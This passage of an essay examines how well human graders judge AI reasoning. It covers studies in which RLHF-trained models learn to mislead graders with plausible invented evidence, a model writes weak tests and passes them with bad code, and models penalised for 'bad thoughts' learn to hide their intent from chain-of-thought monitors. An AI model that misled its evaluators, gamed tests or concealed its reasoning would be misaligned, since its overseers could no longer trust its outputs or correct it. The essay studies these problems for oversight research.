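Graders are not reliable judges of what helps them either. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 participants evaluate reasoning in six formats. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning, on school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles, and the researchers kept only problems it had solved correctly in every format. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked participants to find it. At the end, participants chose the format they liked best.

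| Format | Preferred it | Saw an error in a sound solution | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Chain of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Majority choice among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

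Participants liked the plan-first format best, but they located only 57% of the errors in it, compared with 95% in plain steps. Since only about half of the participants saw an error in any given format, each percentage probably rests on about twenty judgments. This difference is still too large for chance to be a likely explanation, and both formats contained errors in the same problems. The evidence for the other differences is weaker. Plans beat plain steps by 13 votes to 11, and the false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would be consistent with 2 cases in 26 and 5 in 24.

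Participants' opinions of the formats were partly right. They most often chose plain steps as the format that made errors easiest to detect (16 of 50 votes). But they most often chose the chain of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation, and it had the highest rate of false alarms. They also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer (α between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format).

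Lim and colleagues recruited participants in university classes and required only that they were adults who could read English comfortably. Trained graders might do better in every format. Still, a developer could compare displays by how many errors graders find, because asking graders which display they prefer measures the wrong thing.

### Missing steps

People don't lose trust in an AI over errors they don't notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers an AI's moral judgment about a picture and a short text, along with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had a planted omission, contradiction or invented detail. Participants said whether they saw an error and rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7.

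Participants reported an error in 69% of the cases with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with an omission. Since 15.5% also reported an error when the reasoning was sound, some of the 39% were probably guessing. If the same share would have objected to anything they read, only about 28% noticed the omission. Confident wording made errors harder to notice, with participants reporting them 40.5% of the time when the AI sounded confident and 50.4% when it hedged.

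Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who missed the error gave the AI an average trust rating of 3.12, about the same as people who read sound reasoning (3.23), while those who reported an error gave it 1.99. Part of this difference may arise because people who distrust AI, or disagree with its verdict, look harder for errors.

These were moral scenarios, in which people can reasonably disagree about what a judgment requires, and the participants weren't experts. Mathematics has a stricter standard for what a step must include. But omissions are easy to miss in both proofs and moral arguments, and a proof that skips its hardest step can read very smoothly, so a trained grader has to ask what justifies each line.

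### Machine-checked proof

Lean and similar programs accept a proof only if every inference follows from the rules. Someone first has to write the theorem and its proof in a formal language. The check is then quick, confident wording doesn't affect it, and it fails if the proof has a gap the program can't fill. This is almost ideal feedback for a grader. A developer could have her grade an ordinary proof, then have someone formalise it and show her whether it passed.

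A rejection from a proof checker such as Lean is harder to interpret than an acceptance, because the proof may be right but clumsily translated into formal language. An acceptance proves only the formal statement, so people must still judge whether that statement means the same as the original theorem. *TaoBench* (2026) tested this judgment on problems from an analysis textbook. Three judges who knew both the mathematics and Lean compared pairs of formal statements, and their agreement was 0.89 on Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance. People can evidently make this judgment well on textbook material.

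Research papers are harder to grade. In *FormalTCS* (2026), experts working on theoretical computer science agreed 93% of the time on formal proofs, 90% on the wording of theorems and 86% on what a paper's central claims were. The differences are modest, but agreement was highest on formal proofs, which a program can also check, and lowest on identifying the central claims, which requires judgment about what matters.

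Programmers get similar feedback from running tests, but a test covers only the cases someone thought of. In the MONA experiment, the AI wrote weak tests and then passed them with bad code, so a grader who relies on test results needs to know who wrote the tests. Tests run today also can't show some qualities of code, such as whether a design will be easy to change in two years. By then, the grader may have left the project.

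### Cues, feedback and stationarity

The cues for checking a mathematical step are as valid as any, because logic determines whether a line follows from the previous ones. Experts disagree over Olympiad proofs because it is hard to see whether each step follows, and more time, a second reader or a formal check can reduce these disagreements. The cues for judging a step's value are weaker, but a mathematician can often finish the solution and see whether the step helped. Checking whether a program does what it should is similar to grading mathematics, but judging whether its design is wise is closer to judging business strategy.

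Graders of mathematics and code can get feedback, but they don't receive it automatically. PRM800K's graders got some through hidden test problems and lessons on common mistakes. ProcessBench used disagreement among graders to decide which solutions to discard, but a grader whose colleagues outvoted her could learn from this only if somebody told her. A developer can provide feedback cheaply by testing graders on problems with formally checked proofs or well-tested programs.

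The errors that AI systems make change over time, even though the rules for a valid step of algebra don't. A grader who has learned to spot one model's typical errors may not recognise the subtler errors of its successor, which her own grades may have helped to train. I would trust a screened grader to check steps of school and competition mathematics, but I would trust a single expert's verdict on a long research-level proof only after a second expert or a program had checked it.

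## Do a grader's cues stay valid when an AI is trained on the grades?

A mathematics grader who can't recognise a new model's errors can still test her judgement against a proof checker. A grader who relies on looser cues has a harder problem, because her grades influence which cues the next model produces. Intuition stays reliable only while cues keep the same meaning, and training on her grades puts that at risk. Firefighters don't face this risk because fires don't adapt to the commanders who judge them.

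### How training wears out a cue

Suppose a grader judges arguments about a long document and has no time to reread it for each one. She has noticed that people who quote a supporting passage are usually right, because finding a good passage takes careful reading. So she approves arguments that quote one. A reward model trained to predict her grades also gives higher scores to arguments with quotations.

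Training then makes whatever raises the score more common. The AI can earn a higher score by working out the right answer more often or, more easily, by quoting something in every argument. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen to 100 right and 100 wrong arguments if training taught the AI only to quote.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right arguments with a quotation | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
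| Wrong arguments with a quotation | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Arguments the grader approves | 110 of 200 | 185 of 200 |
| Chance that an approved argument is right | 73% | 51% |
| Arguments she misjudges | 50 of 200 | 95 of 200 |

The AI is no better than before, but the grader now approves 93% of its arguments, up from 55%. If nobody tells her which arguments were right, she will naturally conclude that the AI has improved. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people optimise for it.

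The vague phrase in the earlier example misled the grader only because errors became rarer, and she could have corrected for that if she had known the new error rate. Here, the shares of right and wrong arguments that contain the cue have also changed, so knowing how often the AI is right no longer helps her much.

A cue becomes less reliable in training when the AI can produce it more easily than it can produce good work. Quotations, confident wording and tidy structure are easy to produce. A formal proof that Lean accepts remains a reliable cue because the AI can't get one without a valid proof of the formal statement. Most of what a grader notices in a research plan is probably more like a quotation than a Lean proof in this respect.

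### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains an AI against a reward model that imitates people's judgments. The researchers used small language models from about 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but few other experiments have compared human graders' accuracy before and after such training.

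In one task, the AI read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,800 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The graders were 35 freelancers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, the AI wrote a program, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. For both tasks, the researchers first held a trial round to remove graders who were careless or simply agreed with the AI, and they paid more for correct verdicts.

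Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions. The task-specific one imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. The general one imitated the preferences of visitors to a public website that compares chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Their graders typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the AI for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

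| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Graders' error rate | Wrong answers that graders approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After the task-specific training, the graders did worse than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time with two answers to choose from.

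The graders' comments indicate which cues failed after training. Before training, the AI's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so graders could spot them. After training, the invented evidence was plausible and the arguments were consistent. Programmers had looked for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained AI wrote less of it. In one case, the trained AI's program passed every test the grader wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained AI's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the grader's first test, and its simpler structure made the mistake easy to find.

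The flawed reward seems to have caused most of the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself. When the AI was trained on true correctness instead, its answers improved, and it misled graders far less often when it was wrong. Reduced effort doesn't explain the result, since graders used the full three minutes on questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained AI's programs (558 seconds against 540). A few gullible graders don't explain it either, since between 71% and 90% of graders got worse, depending on the set-up.

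The time limits restrict what we can conclude from these results. Few people can read 3,800 words in three minutes, so these graders had to rely on cues, and they were already wrong 43% of the time before the training. An expert with a whole afternoon could have checked the quotations. But the task-specific reward came from people with no time limit, and the AI trained on it still learned to mislead others. Nobody tested whether it would also have fooled the people who graded without a time limit.

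### Newer evidence from AI judges

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, ask whether an AI's written justification helps a reader to tell right answers from wrong ones. They sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and by whether a judge who saw the answer alone, with no justification, judged it correctly. A judge then sees each answer with its justification. The measure of verifiability is

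*v_bal = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4*

where each v is the share of one group that the judge gets right after reading the justification. The equal weights matter. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything is right 90% of the time too, but scores 1 on the two groups of right answers and 0 on the two groups of wrong ones, so v_bal is 0.5.

The errors most relevant to cue decay are the hard-to-spot ones, which are wrong answers that looked right to a judge who saw no justification. On grade-school mathematics, judges who read the justifications of Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model, caught 71.7% of these errors before preference training and 60.2% after it. Preference training teaches a model to favour the kind of response that readers prefer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it made all the model's answers more fluent and so removed signs of error from the wrong ones.

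That fall is weak evidence. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to 82% at the same stage, so a sample of 200 questions would contain only about 36 wrong answers, and only some of those were hard to spot. The finished version of the same model scores 65.6% on this group in one table in the paper and 50.6% in another, a bigger difference than the fall itself. Zhu and colleagues followed two small models through preference training on four sets of questions. The figure fell in six of the eight cases and rose in two, mostly by small amounts.

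In nearly all of the paper, the judges were also AI models, three small commercial ones. The exception is a study with 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test. Each judged eight answers to competition-level problems without a justification and eight with one, and had up to four minutes per answer. They judged 127 of 152 answers correctly (83.6%) without the justification and 123 of 152 (80.9%) with it, so the justifications may have made no difference. The students could solve many of the problems themselves, and perhaps had little to gain from reading someone else's solution. The study didn't compare answers from before and after preference training, so it is not evidence that training misled the students.

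Differences between models are larger. On an exam that covers many academic subjects, the AI judges caught 48% of the hard-to-spot errors made by OLMo2-7B, a small model that got 56% of the questions right. They caught only 5% of those made by DeepSeek-V3, which got 83% right. But a stronger model's errors tend to be on harder questions, where the judges are also more likely to be wrong. Its errors could therefore be harder to catch even if training had left every cue intact.

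### Research ideas before and after the work

Arithmetic problems and reading questions have known answers, but graders of research ideas have to judge them before anyone has tried them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 ideas for research on language models, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers had already rated each idea from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote it. Each of 43 participants was then randomly assigned one idea from the topics they had chosen, spent 103 hours on average carrying it out, and wrote a short paper. Finally, 58 experts, about a third of whom had also reviewed the ideas, reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

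| Average score | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The "effectiveness" score was a prediction before the work and a judgment of the experimental results afterwards. Reviewers had expected the AI's ideas to work better than the human ones by more than a point, but this advantage disappeared. All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

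One cue that failed was an ambitious evaluation plan. Six of the AI's ideas promised an evaluation by human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and a reviewer had praised one of the ideas for this. The people carrying out the ideas used automatic evaluations instead to save time and money. An ambitious plan is a reasonable cue in human proposals, because a person who expects to do the work has a reason not to promise too much. An AI that won't do the work has no such reason. These six ideas explain only a small part of the fall, though, which remained significant when Si and colleagues left them out.

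Most of the reviewers were different people the second time, but this is unlikely to explain the result. The two groups came from similar populations and used similar guidelines, and if the second group had simply been stricter, scores for the human ideas should have fallen as much as scores for the AI ideas. A more serious alternative is that reviewers looked at different things. After the work was done, they commented much more on experimental design, missing comparisons and results, and the AI's ideas may have been weaker on these points all along. The first judgment would still have failed, but it might have failed because reviewers lacked information, not because a cue had lost its meaning.

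Another explanation is that disappointing results may have lowered the reviewers' opinion of everything else about a project, as the patient's death did in the experiments on outcome bias. Carrying out an idea shouldn't make it less original, yet novelty scores fell by a full point for the AI ideas and didn't fall for the human ideas. The people who worked on AI ideas also spent less time on them (94 hours on average, against 113), although reviewers rated both groups as equally faithful to the original idea.

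Forty-three ideas are too few to establish that the AI's ideas ended up worse than the human ones. The difference is significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but not if each idea counts once, and the four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent. The steady average for human ideas doesn't show that reviewers could pick out the good ones, and in most cases scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated.

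Si and colleagues also did not compare an AI before and after training on grades, so they can't show that such training made the cues unreliable. A model that has only learned to predict text has already picked up the style of good research proposals, and that alone might make the cues unreliable. The study is better evidence that cues from human work don't transfer to an AI's work than that they become less reliable over time.

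### Training for legibility

One reply is to train the AI so that its reasoning is easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics without this aim, rewarding it only for right final answers. The model became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. Human graders with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate.

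Training on correctness produced solutions that graders couldn't follow, whereas Wen and colleagues found that training on approval produced arguments that misled graders. When they trained a model on correct answers to reading questions as a check, its explanations were unconvincing and graders often chose "unsure", so those graders at least knew that they needed help.

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover's prompt assigns it either a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it. The researchers then train a fresh verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions from both roles, and the next round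 begins.

Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and human graders judged them more accurately and faster. By the end they were as easy for people to judge as the solutions the model wrote at the start. But the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only on right answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The verifier's size relative to the prover also mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

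Later work tries to avoid the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form, which improved legibility without lowering accuracy. The paper leaves precise measurement of the gain with human graders to future work. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers don't agree on what legibility means. Some test whether weak judges can reject bad answers, and others test whether a person can follow the text. The second test is easier to pass without helping a grader, because a text that reads smoothly from line to line can still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in.

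Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite solutions to school problems as numbered steps, in formal prose or more concisely, and every rewrite made AI judges worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges improved when the rewrites compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. On factual questions, the reliable gains came from adding a stronger model's check of each claim. In both cases the reader received evidence from outside the original argument, which the AI that wrote it could not have supplied by writing more convincingly.

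### Retraining the graders

A developer can also teach graders new cues for each model as the old ones stop working. The best evidence that this can work comes from the verifiers in the prover-verifier game. As they trained on newer solutions, the sneaky prover generally needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled them. When the verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, it could no longer fool them after the initial round, at least within the training time the researchers allowed.

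The verifiers had advantages that human graders rarely have. Every problem had a known answer, and the researchers had added 100,000 synthetic problems, divided between the two players. A person learns from far fewer examples, and by the earlier calculation she needs about 85 known outcomes to establish a single cue with a correlation of 0.3. A mathematics grader can get those in a few days. But if the developer always replaces the model before the outcomes arrive, the grader will always be learning about a model that is no longer in use.

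Retraining also teaches a grader that a cue no longer works, but it may not give her another. Someone who learns that 90% of wrong arguments now contain a quotation will stop trusting quotations, but she still has to judge the next argument. If her new grades feed the next round of training, the AI is rewarded for imitating whatever she looks for instead. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds, and people found them harder to spot in a pilot study, which the researchers say had design flaws.

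Deliberately deceptive solutions could still be good material for teaching human graders, because their errors are known and are the ones the current model hides best. A developer who prefers not to build a model that writes such solutions could at least retest graders on each new model's work, with some known errors mixed in, before relying on their grades.

Inspecting a model's internal activity isn't yet a substitute for reading its text. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses this activity and had identified a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but on their own trained model it did little better than guessing.

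### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

Training can also ruin cues that people use for purposes other than grading. Developers increasingly monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for signs that it intends to cheat or cause harm. These signs are useful cues because a model that writes that it will fake a test result is probably about to do so.

Now suppose a grader reads the same text and lowers the reward when she finds a bad intention in it. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the intention or by not writing it down, and training rewards both equally. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent. The monitor would then see clean reasoning and have less reason to investigate.

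OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes early guidelines for the large reinforcement learning runs behind the company's newest models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. If no reward depends on that reasoning, training doesn't directly encourage the model to make it look good. The same argument applies to human graders, since the incentive comes from the reward.

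Such a rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had read the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examines OpenAI's evidence that this did not damage monitoring, and mostly agrees with the analysis.

Withholding an AI's reasoning from the grader removes one pressure on that reasoning but leaves others. In Kirchner and colleagues' first experiment, the solutions became unreadable even though the reward depended only on the final answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI now measures it during training as well as before release. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard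 to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's monitorability decreased.

The guideline conflicts with process supervision, because graders can't judge reasoning they don't see. A developer can reduce the conflict by having the model think in a chain of thought that nobody grades, then write an explanation or a plan for graders to judge. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a similar split between the model's reasoning and its proof that the answer is correct, to avoid the legibility tax.

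In mathematics, graders lose little by not grading some of the AI's text, because they can check whether a proof is valid however the model found it. They can't check whether a business plan or a policy will work, so they want to know why the AI recommends it. But training has shaped the explanation they read to win their approval, and the AI's actual reasons may be in the text they aren't allowed to grade.

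## Do researchers get the feedback needed to grade research reasoning?

A researcher who runs an experiment often learns within hours or days whether her guess about the result was right. Someone who grades the reasoning in another person's plan or finished paper gets worse feedback, because she mostly learns how other people scored it.

### What reviewers and supervisors hear back

| Feedback | Usual delay | What it tells her |
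|---|---|---|
| Results of her own experiments | hours to months | what happened |
| Results of a student's project that she approved | months to years | what happened, with her help |
| Other reviewers' scores and the final decision | weeks to months | colleagues' opinions |
| An editor's rating of her review, at the few journals that send one | weeks | one colleague's opinion |
| Citations | years | what colleagues noticed and used |
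| Another team's attempt to replicate a finding | years, if ever | whether the finding held up |

A supervisor learns how projects turned out, but only the ones she approved and then helped along, which is the selective feedback described earlier. Few findings are replicated, and most of the other feedback researchers get is opinion.

Reviewers' opinions would still be useful feedback if they tracked quality closely, but reviewers barely agree with one another. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. This implies that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. Two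 committees accepting a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the actual agreement of about 75% gives a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.33. Individual reviewers agree even less. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports a κ of 0.047 in a panel of 48 management experts, and 0.17 across 48 earlier studies.

The same paper shows that language models can still learn from this noisy record. After training on publication records from eight social sciences, they sorted research ideas better than experienced human gatekeepers did. But they learned to predict journals' decisions, and even a reviewer who learned perfectly from such records would know what journals accept, whether or not the findings were true. Citations have a similar problem. *TastyBench* measured research taste by how quickly papers gather citations,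 and reports a suspicion that this measure is flawed.

### Forecasting which idea will work

Testing whether researchers can tell good ideas from bad ones requires asking them about ideas whose results are known. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) did this with pairs of ideas from conference papers. Both ideas in a pair had the same goal, such as getting around a chatbot's safety rules, and researchers were asked which one had done better on most of the source paper's benchmarks.

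The study team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. About two thirds of the recruits had published on their topic. The recruits judged 45 pairs in all, spending about nine minutes on each. The study team also trained a language model on 6,000 older pairs with known winners and had it judge the same 45.

| Judge | Right, out of 45 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
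| Majority vote of the five experts | 22 (48.9%) | 35% to 63% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 (60.0%) | 45% to 73% |
| Trained model | 29 (64.4%) | 50% to 77% |

With only 45 pairs, the intervals are wide. If the model and the experts were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, their scores would still differ by seven or more pairs about one time in six. The experts' true accuracy could well be 60%. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as a challenging set, and the model did worse on them than on the others.

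Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores, so the 60% for the best experts isn't evidence that a few people have the skill. If five people judge nine pairs by tossing coins, the luckiest will get about 69% right on average. The best experts scored lower than that, perhaps because the experts tended to make the same choices, which makes it less likely that one of them will get a high score by luck.

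Individual experts sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between NeurIPS committees. But a voter is part of the majority more often than not, whatever he knows. Five coin-flippers split 5–0 in 1 case out of 16, 4–1 in 5 and 3–2 in 10, so on average

(1 × 5 + 5 × 4 + 10 × 3) / (16 × 5) = 55/80 = 68.75%

of them are on the majority side. The experts were 6 points above that. In terms of pairs of people, the figure means that any two experts agreed somewhere between 55% and 63% of the time, against 50% for coins.

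The excess over 68.75% is small but more than luck would usually produce in 45 pairs, so the experts probably shared some cues. Those cues didn't lead them to the winner. Wen and colleagues name one possible cue, the amount of mathematics in an idea. On pairs where the idea with more mathematics had lost, the experts often chose it anyway.

### Are there cues that the experts missed?

Before training, the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a tool for searching older papers, and it got about 52% of 1,585 test pairs right. After training on the 6,000 resolved pairs, it got 77% right. Every test pair contained at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. This suggests that descriptions of research ideas contain valid cues, and that experts don't use them because nobody has ever shown them thousands of predictions with the answers.

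The model's starting score of 52% may already reflect some knowledge, although it looks like chance. The model saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and its answer counted only if it picked the right idea both times. Someone guessing afresh each time would score 25% under that rule. The rule also made the trained model's 77% harder to reach than if it had seen each pair only once, as the experts did.

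A more serious worry is that a model could pick the winner without judging the ideas. Both ideas come from the same paper, and authors seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so a model could do well by working out which description is the authors' own proposal. To reduce this risk, Wen and colleagues described each older method from its original paper instead of from the newer paper's short summary, and they removed results and dates. They also measured accuracy separately on pairs where the newer idea had won and pairs where it had lost, and found little difference.

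They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other giveaways, such as "the winner is more specialised", and kept 289 that could be tested. The trained model averaged 81.3% on pairs where the giveaway pointed to the winner and 68.5% on pairs where it pointed the wrong way. So the model relies somewhat on surface features, but also on something else.

The cleanest test used unpublished ideas from a project in which Si and colleagues had researchers carry out human and AI ideas. The model predicted whether each idea had beaten its baseline and was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). This sample is also small, and the interval for the model's accuracy runs from 47% to 78%. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the ideas beat their baselines. If two thirds did not, always predicting failure would have been slightly more accurate than the model.

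A follow-up suggests that whatever the model learned doesn't generalize well. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, where the competing ideas usually come from different papers. They trained small models of 8 billion parameters and scored them by the same strict rule.

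| Test | Best small model after training | GPT-5, untrained for the task |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same collection | 77.1% | 61.1% |
| The test pairs of Wen and colleagues | 67.5% | not tested |
| Other fields, such as speech synthesis | 49.1% | 46.0% |

The first row is the weakest evidence because training and test pairs often come from the same leaderboard, so a model can learn which kind of method tends to do well on a particular benchmark. In other fields, the trained models did about as well as GPT-5. That is still above 25%, so some cues carry over, but most of what a forecaster learns from language benchmarks seems to be specific to them.

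Most of the trained models also favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. Recency is a fair cue on a leaderboard, where scores rise over time, but it has little to do with an idea's merits.

Accurate forecasts also came without good reasons, which is a further difficulty for process supervision. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was 48% accurate when trained to write out its reasoning before choosing, and 77% accurate when trained just to name the winner. Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning to get reasoning models above 70%, but the reasoning sometimes got worse during training. One model stopped giving reasons, and another came to justify its choice by saying that an idea was "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates. A grader who marked only the written reasons would have rejected some very good forecasters.

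### Would the same feedback work on people?

The other half of the inference is that experts would do better if they got the feedback. Neither study tested this, because neither trained any people. The information isn't secret, since the 6,000 training pairs came from published papers of the kind the experts read for work.

A researcher who reads a paper learns about the method and its result almost together, so she never has to make a prediction that could turn out wrong. Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight suggest that she'll then think the result was more foreseeable than it was. The model, by contrast, had to choose first and got a correction after every choice.

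People could practise in the same way. At nine minutes a pair, 6,000 pairs would take about 900 hours, or 23 weeks of full-time work, though a few hundred might be enough to learn a strong cue. I wouldn't assume this would work, because people in the laboratory studies learned little about complicated tasks from outcomes alone. They needed someone to explain the cues, and a model that only picks winners can't do that.

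### Training the reviewers

Journals have tried other ways to improve their reviewers. The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers. The *Annals of Emergency Medicine* tried sending reviewers the editor's rating of their review, training them, and having new reviewers talk to a senior one before submitting a review. The *BMJ* compared workshops and a self-teaching package with no training.

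None of this improved the reviews on average. The estimate is imprecise, the trials gave quite different results, and all four were at high risk of bias from people dropping out, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

The *BMJ* trial is the most informative of the four. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that reviewers who used the self-teaching package, unlike those who went to the workshop, found more errors in manuscripts and recommended rejection more often. The improvement didn't last. It makes sense that teaching reviewers what to check helps them find errors for a while. The increase in recommended rejections is harder to interpret, since reviewers could recommend more rejections simply by becoming stricter.

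Training seems to help reviewers most with using the rating scale. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) had 75 public health professors score summaries of grant proposals, and showed some of them a short training video. Those who watched it agreed more with each other, and their scores matched the scale's definitions more closely, whether or not they had reviewed grants before. But a reviewer can learn what each score means without learning to predict which proposals will produce useful results. The training that funders give is similar, according to *What makes an effective grants peer reviewer?*, and covers the criteria, scoring and conflicts of interest.

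Experience doesn't obviously help either. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that reviewers get worse over time and miss errors that researchers planted in manuscripts. *The Peer Review Process* says most reviewers learn the job as young scientists by watching their mentors, and suggests that training fails because long-time reviewers have ingrained habits. Boredom would explain the decline just as well. Either way, Kahneman and Klein would expect this of people who do a task for decades without finding out how often they were right.

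The reviewers in these trials got an editor's opinion or a lesson, but no programme told them which of the papers they had recommended turned out to be correct. The trials therefore don't show that feedback is useless to reviewers.

### When results do arrive

Replications could supply this feedback. When a team repeats a published study, anyone who wrote down beforehand how likely it was to hold up can compare that forecast with the result. This is much better feedback than a journal's decision, though a failed replication sometimes means only that the second team did something differently. It is also slow. A reviewer who forecast ten replications a year would need most of a decade to establish that even a moderately strong cue is predictive. And a replication only tests whether a finding is true, so she would still get no feedback on her judgment of whether it was worth looking for.

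Forecasts of new experiments can be checked sooner. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts in the natural sciences predicted the results of experiments from descriptions and were right about 20% of the time. This figure can't be compared with the 49% above, which came from choosing between two ideas. But the experts were well calibrated, so their confidence was a good guide to how often they were right. The models in the study were about as accurate, but their confidence was a poor guide. Kahneman and Klein warn against relying on an expert's feeling of certainty. Working scientists may be a partial exception for experiments in their own field, because they have seen many of their own predictions fail in the lab.

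Feedback comes fastest when researchers can run one experiment after another on a computer. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 experts and 20 AI models worked on open-ended machine-learning problems by proposing experiments in sequence. A separate AI wrote the code, ran it and reported the result, so the test measured the choice of experiments rather than programming skill. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best expert on each problem with 2.3 times less computing (interval 1.15 to 4.37).

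When research outcomes arrive within hours, a developer can train on them and has little reason to ask a human which experiment looks promising. Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately chose problems that give quick feedback and are easy to verify. Someone else had also already decided that each problem was worth solving.

Even quick results can be ambiguous. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), AI agents each read a recent paper, proposed five small experiments and ranked them. Other AI systems then tried to run all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, whereas supervisors of human researchers don't get to see every proposed experiment tried.

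The agents had stated in advance what result would count as a success. In one case, four of them proposed essentially the same test. Three said that a difference of 5 percentage points would count, and their experiments succeeded. The fourth required 8 points and its experiment failed, although the reviewers (also AI models) read all four results as support for the idea. The difference between "succeeded" and "failed" therefore reflected the thresholds the agents had chosen. As far as Kanke could tell, the agents' top choices were no better than the experiments they had written down first.

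### Experts who grade AI research

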